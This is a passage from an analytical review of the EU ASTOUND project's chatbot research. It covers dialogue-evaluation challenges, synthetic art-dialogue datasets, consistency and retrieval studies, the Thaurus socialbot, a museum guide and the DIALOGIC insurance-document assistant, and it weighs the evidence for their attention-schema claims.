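UPM researchers also helped to organise evaluation tracks in the Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC), a series of research competitions. *Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Rodríguez-Cantelar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the track at DSTC 11. Teams built evaluators that had to work in English, Spanish and Chinese, or keep working when the organisers paraphrased the text. The organisers ranked the evaluators by how well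 their scores correlated with human ratings. For some of the English data, Rodríguez-Cantelar and colleagues found that agreement between human raters was almost random until they used a selected pool of workers.

The publication list on CORDIS also includes a 2025 overview of the evaluation track at DSTC 12. Going by the overview's title, the track dealt with dimensionality, language, culture and safety.

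#### Register, adaptation and coherence

The evaluators cover ASTOUND's three social outcomes unevenly:

- **Register:** None of the evaluator papers from 2022 to 2024 gives it a separate score. A rater might mark down an overly formal reply as inappropriate, but the score would not show why. In *xDial-Eval*, the translated conversations keep their English ratings, so a translation that addressed a child too formally would lose no marks.
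- **Adaptation:** This has no score of its own either. A reply can be relevant to a question about a painting and still be far too difficult for the nine-year-old who asked it.
- **Coherence:** *xDial-Eval*, the comparison of language models and DSTC 11 all include it, but mostly for short conversations. In the comparison, the datasets average between 6 and 21 utterances per conversation. The Panel of Experts learned from contexts of one to four utterances, so it is poorly suited to catching a museum guide that contradicts what it told a visitor half an hour earlier.

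Researchers could ask a modern language model to score register and adaptation directly. They would first need to check its scores against human ratings of those two qualities.

### The Turing-Graziano test and the Hamburg comparison

The project also planned to measure consciousness with the Turing-Graziano test. The project's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, on CORDIS, states that the test would evaluate both people and chatbots, but does not describe its questions or what would count as passing.

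The name suggests a conversation in which a judge decides whether the other party is aware, as in Alan Turing's proposal for testing machines. If that was the plan, it would have had a serious weakness. Language models learn from huge amounts of text in which people describe what they notice, feel and think about, so they can talk convincingly about awareness whether or not they have an attention schema. Testing for consciousness in ASTOUND's sense would also require examining the system's internal workings. For example, researchers could ask a chatbot which part of a visitor's message it was concentrating on, then compare the answer with its attention weights.

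UKE planned to compare a "conscious" chatbot with an ordinary one, which would have been the closest the project came to testing its hypothesis. The comparison required a working chatbot with an attention schema, but the published schema experiments did not extend to conversation.

No published version of the test or the comparison was found, and none of the titles on the CORDIS list mentions either. The partners may have described them in their deliverables.

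## Context-aware chatbots: the datasets, the museum guide and the document assistant

In May 2024, ASTOUND's partners turned from the attention schema architecture to building "contextually aware" tools. In its success story, the European Innovation Council credits its support with letting the project "pivot fast" when large language models "reshaped the field". The partners released a document assistant in December 2024 and a museum guide in May 2025.

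The explanation is plausible, partly because fluent chatbots left an attention schema less to improve. A module like ASAC also needs a model whose attention layers the developer can change. By 2024, anyone could pay a large company to use a fluent chatbot, but developers who use a model this way can usually change only its instructions and the text it receives.

### Context awareness and attention schemas

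In the prototypes, context awareness means that the chatbot has information beyond the user's latest question, such as a profile of the user, a memory of earlier remarks, passages from relevant documents, or a photograph.

If a nine-year-old says that dark paintings frighten her, a context-aware museum guide could store this and later suggest a sunny landscape. A guide with an attention schema would also have a model of its own attention. It might detect that it was attending mostly to the painter's technique and hardly at all to the child's fear, and correct the balance.

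The guide can remember her fear without any such model, so a good context-aware chatbot is not evidence that an attention schema works.

### Dialogues written by language models

UPM needed conversations to train a museum chatbot, and used language models to write them. Gil-Martín, Luna-Jiménez and colleagues (2024), in *A dataset of synthetic art dialogues with ChatGPT*, describe the first large set. They started from ArtEmis, an existing collection in which people recorded their emotional reactions to about 80,000 artworks. They chose roughly 100 artworks for each of eight emotions: amusement, awe, contentment, excitement, anger, disgust, fear and sadness. ChatGPT then wrote dialogues from prompts that specified:

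- **The painting:** its title, artist, artistic movement and usual emotional effect.
- **The chatbot:** a tutor who quizzes the visitor or a guide who mainly describes the work. It either stays neutral or is "anthropic", which means that it expresses emotions or opinions.
- **The visitor:** an emotion, a role, a favourite artistic movement, and polite or rude behaviour.

This produced 13,870 dialogues about 799 artworks. The visitor is neutral in 46% of them, and the eight emotions are spread fairly evenly across most of the rest. The dataset and the code are public.

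The researchers checked the dialogues by having ChatGPT reconstruct the original specifications from the finished text. It recovered the artist's name in 99% of cases but the visitor's emotion in only 9%. The emotion figure may be low partly because ChatGPT had to name the emotion without a list of options.

ChatGPT also classified the chatbot as neutral or anthropic, and its labels matched the original instructions 92% of the time. However, the same model had written the dialogues, and some were very easy to classify. In one sample dialogue from the same research group, the visitor asks for a personal opinion and the neutral expert replies that it does not give any.

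The rude visitors were less successful. Gil-Martín and colleagues found the visitors' remarks mild, and the programs that screened for offensive language often reacted to words in the paintings' titles.

In *Evaluating emotional and subjective responses in synthetic art-related dialogues*, Luna-Jiménez, Gil-Martín and colleagues (2024) compared the language model's judgement with simpler programs that score sentiment and subjectivity using word lists and rules. On 730 test dialogues, the language model agreed with the instructions in 82% of cases and the simpler programs in 68%. The 79% reported for these programs in the paper's abstract comes from the 100 dialogues the researchers used to tune them.

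The researchers then considered which dialogues to keep. Of the test dialogues, 57% matched the instructions on every measure and 93% matched on at least one. A developer who wanted the cleanest training data would therefore discard 43% of the dialogues.

#### The second museum dataset

UPM researchers trained their own chatbot on the first dataset. Rachidi, Ezzakri and colleagues (2025), in *Design, Generation and Evaluation of a Synthetic Dialogue Dataset*, report that many of the dataset's dialogues were incoherent and that some contained invented information about the artworks. They used a newer GPT-4 model to write about 12,500 replacement dialogues, covering 821 artworks. To reduce invented information, they dropped artworks whose artist the model could not name even with hints.

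The new visitors differ in age, knowledge, mood, gender, ethnicity and appearance. Some come in groups of up to four, some are in a hurry, and some conversations include an interruption such as a fire alarm. A GPT-4 model then read the dialogues and tried to identify the settings behind them:

| Setting | Correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Artist's name | 94.7% |
| Visitor's emotion | 86.2% |
| Chatbot's tone | 81.1% |
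| Visitor's knowledge | 80.8% |
| Visitor in a hurry | 77.0% |
| Visitor's ethnicity | 61.1% |
| Type of interruption | 58.3% |

Accuracy was very low for gender, which most of the dialogues left out. Rachidi and colleagues think this is because OpenAI trains its models to avoid gender bias.

These checks measure whether a trait is visible in the dialogue, not whether the chatbot responded to it well. In the paper's sample dialogue, an angry child in a hurry asks why a painting looks so weird. The chatbot replies that the painting's dark colours reflect anger and chaos. When the child insists on leaving, the chatbot says that the anger in the painting connects to the child's own feelings. A program can easily identify the emotion in this exchange, but the chatbot responds to the child clumsily.

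When Rachidi and colleagues published their paper in May 2025, six months before the project's planned end, they had not yet asked people to rate the dialogues or a chatbot trained on them. They mention the attention schema theory only under future work, as a basis for modelling visitors' minds.

#### Dialogues with pictures

In *DREAM*, Mallo, Estecha-Garitagoitia and colleagues (2026) worked outside the museum setting. They used AI models to give each speaker in 1,000 dialogues a detailed persona and portrait, and to add pictures of key moments. The resource is meant partly for studying whether a character's appearance stays the same from one picture to the next.

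The public release of *DREAM* contains 750 dialogues and 5,190 scene images under a non-commercial licence. It includes all 250 dialogues that people rated for realism, consistency and how well the images fit the text. This is more human checking than Rachidi and colleagues did, but people rated illustrated dialogues, not a chatbot's behaviour towards a user.

### Consistency, memory and factual answers

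Other UPM papers deal with abilities that a socially competent chatbot would need.

Rodríguez-Cantelar, Estecha-Garitagoitia and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Detection of Inconsistencies and Hierarchical Topic Classification*, looked for chatbots that change their answers when users rephrase a question. Suppose ten users ask a chatbot for its favourite painter in different words. It answers "Goya" six times, "Monet" three times and "I don't have one" once. The method works like this:

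1. It groups the questions by topic, then by meaning.
2. It removes answers that have little to do with the question.
3. It sorts the remaining answers into clusters with similar meanings.
4. It uses the number of clusters as an estimate of how many different answers the chatbot gave. Here the estimate should be three.

The estimates had a mean squared error of 3.4 for smaller models and 4.9 for recent large ones, so they were typically off by about two answers. That is a large error if the chatbot gave only two or three. The method can also pick the most typical answer for the chatbot to use in future. But it compares only answers to similar questions, so it could miss contradictions between a guide's answers about two different paintings.

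The paper on remembering personal facts is Villa-Monedero, Bellver and colleagues (2024), in *STEPI*. Going by its full title, the system extracts personal information from dialogue as three-part facts called triplets. The frightened child's remark might become "visitor – fears – dark paintings". A chatbot could look this up half an hour later, but it would still have to recognise when the fact mattered.

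#### Whole texts or retrieved passages

A museum guide also needs to get its facts right. A common approach is retrieval, in which a program searches a collection for passages relevant to the question and passes them to the language model. *Context or Retrieval?* (Ramos-Varela, Bellver-Soler and colleagues, 2025) compared this with giving a model all the available text about the painting.

The researchers used 1,020 paintings, each with a museum text and an AI-written description. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 12 questions and answers per painting, half for beginners and half for experts, and the researchers inspected about a tenth of them by hand. A program then scored how closely each system's output matched the reference answer in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match.

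The model with the full text scored 0.879, and the best retrieval method scored 0.698. This comparison favours the full text because the researchers scored the raw retrieved passages, without having a language model turn them into answers as a finished chatbot would. A raw passage will usually look less like a reference answer, even if it contains the right fact.

The full text for a painting averaged only 635 words, so it fitted easily into the model's input. Using the full text is therefore sensible once the guide knows which painting the visitor means, but a question about a whole museum would involve far more text. A high similarity score doesn't guarantee accuracy, since an answer with the wrong date could still be very close in meaning to the right one.

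### Thaurus, the socialbot

Early in the project, the fifth Alexa Prize SocialBot Grand Challenge gave UPM its best chance to test a chatbot on the public. *THAURUS* (2023), by Estecha-Garitagoitia, Rodríguez-Cantelar and colleagues, describes the university's entry in this Amazon contest for chatbots that can talk about almost anything. People spoke to Thaurus through Amazon's Echo devices, about topics from films and politics to health and animals.

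Amazon gave first prize to a team from the University of California, Santa Barbara, and the prize for scientific innovation to Stanford. According to *Advancing open domain dialog*, an overview of the contest, the highest seven-day average user rating at the end of the final feedback phase was 3.50. That figure is for the best entry, not Thaurus, whose average over the same period cannot have been higher.

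Thaurus also probably did not contain ASTOUND's attention schema, which the partners were still developing. Its clearest contribution was real conversation data, which Rodríguez-Cantelar, Estecha-Garitagoitia and colleagues used to test a program that identifies what a user is talking about. The program reached 81% accuracy for broad topics and 62% for narrower ones, though the broad-topic labels it was scored against came from Amazon's own classifier.

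### The museum guide

The guide grew out of ASSIST, the five-month spin-off in 2025. ASTOUND's *Awarded an EIC Booster Grant* announces that it would improve museum visits by "leveraging artificial awareness". The ASSIST report on CORDIS describes the technology in more detail. Based on the parts it lists, a child's question about a painting might pass through the guide roughly as follows:

1. The child photographs the painting and asks aloud, "Why is the dog sad?" The guide converts the speech to text and recognises the painting.
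2. It retrieves information from a database of museum content, which stores facts as a network of linked entries.
3. It takes the child's profile into account, so that the answer will be short and simple. An expert would get more depth.
4. A language model writes the reply, and the guide may recommend something else to see.
5. A separate program, the "shield", checks the reply for quality and safety.
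6. The child hears or reads the answer in their own language.

None of these parts models the guide's own attention. The shield monitors the guide, but it checks only what the guide is about to tell the visitor. The museum's facts, the profile and the photograph describe the outside world.

The publication list on CORDIS includes two papers on the museum assistant and a 2026 paper on Orchestra, an architecture that uses many small services to create personalised experiences. The papers' titles mention personalisation, multiple agents and multimodal input, but not attention schemas.

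The ASSIST team consulted 35 museum professionals across Europe about what the guide should do. It also generated more than 6,000 synthetic dialogues and tested them with human and AI-based evaluation, but the report gives no scores. The team then demonstrated the guide to a focus group of 30 cultural leaders, who showed strong interest in future pilots.

This is useful evidence that museums might want such a guide, but much weaker evidence of how the guide treats visitors, because a museum director at a demonstration is in a different position from a bored teenager or a frightened child. The report lists large-scale pilots in real museums as future work.

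### The document assistant

Indeep AI's prototype, DIALOGIC, is meant to help people understand complicated documents, starting with insurance contracts. Its two main parts are JedAI, an assistant that runs in a web browser, and the Dynamic Portable Document Format (DPDF), a new kind of document intended to be easier to explain.

Suppose a retired man wants to know whether his home insurance covers a burst pipe. The policy covers "sudden escape of water", but a later clause excludes homes left empty for more than 30 days. An assistant with good theory of mind might infer that he has overlooked the exclusion and ask whether he spends the winter elsewhere.

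The European Innovation Council (EIC) describes a much more ambitious product on its page about the company, calling DIALOGIC a protocol that "instantly reveals deception, hidden risks, and tricks in documents". The page lists initial functional testing and preliminary pilot tests in the first half of 2025, but no results. It also lists the *Nature Human Behaviour* study of theory of mind among the company's publications. That study tested GPT and LLaMA models on short stories, so it cannot show that DIALOGIC can infer what a policyholder has missed.

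DIALOGIC won an EIC Transition grant in January 2026. The page lists the grant as 2.5 million euros, although it also lists an overall EU contribution of 5.8 million. The company plans to use the grant to take technology that works in the laboratory and demonstrate it in realistic conditions. It plans pilots in 2026 and 2027 and full market entry in 2028.

The planned system includes a theory-of-mind component. The page does not list an attention schema, either for this system or among the parts that ASTOUND handed over for document analysis. A useful pilot would give people the same insurance policy with and without JedAI and ask them what the policy covers.

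### Prototypes and funding as results

The European Innovation Council's success story says ASTOUND's agents have "genuine social competence and dynamic Theory of Mind capabilities" because the project put the attention schema theory into practice. The published tests of the project's conversational work check whether a program can identify a visitor's mood in a synthetic dialogue, whether a chatbot repeats its answers consistently, and whether an answer about a painting resembles a reference answer. These abilities could all contribute to social competence, but none of the tests compares a chatbot that has an attention schema with one that doesn't, or measures how well the museum guide or DIALOGIC treats its users.

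Another, more practical argument for the project in the success story is that the partners turned their research into two working prototypes. Indeep AI then won money to develop DIALOGIC further. UPM's own proposal, AIDA, received a Seal of Excellence, the quality label the EU gives to strong proposals it lacks the budget to fund.

These are real achievements for a research project, especially one that had to change direction halfway through. The Transition grant also suggests that reviewers saw promise in DIALOGIC, since Indeep AI describes the process as highly competitive and its early applications failed. However, the council that awarded the grant had also funded ASTOUND, and reviewers could support a promising plan for an insurance product whether or not an attention schema makes chatbots better companions.
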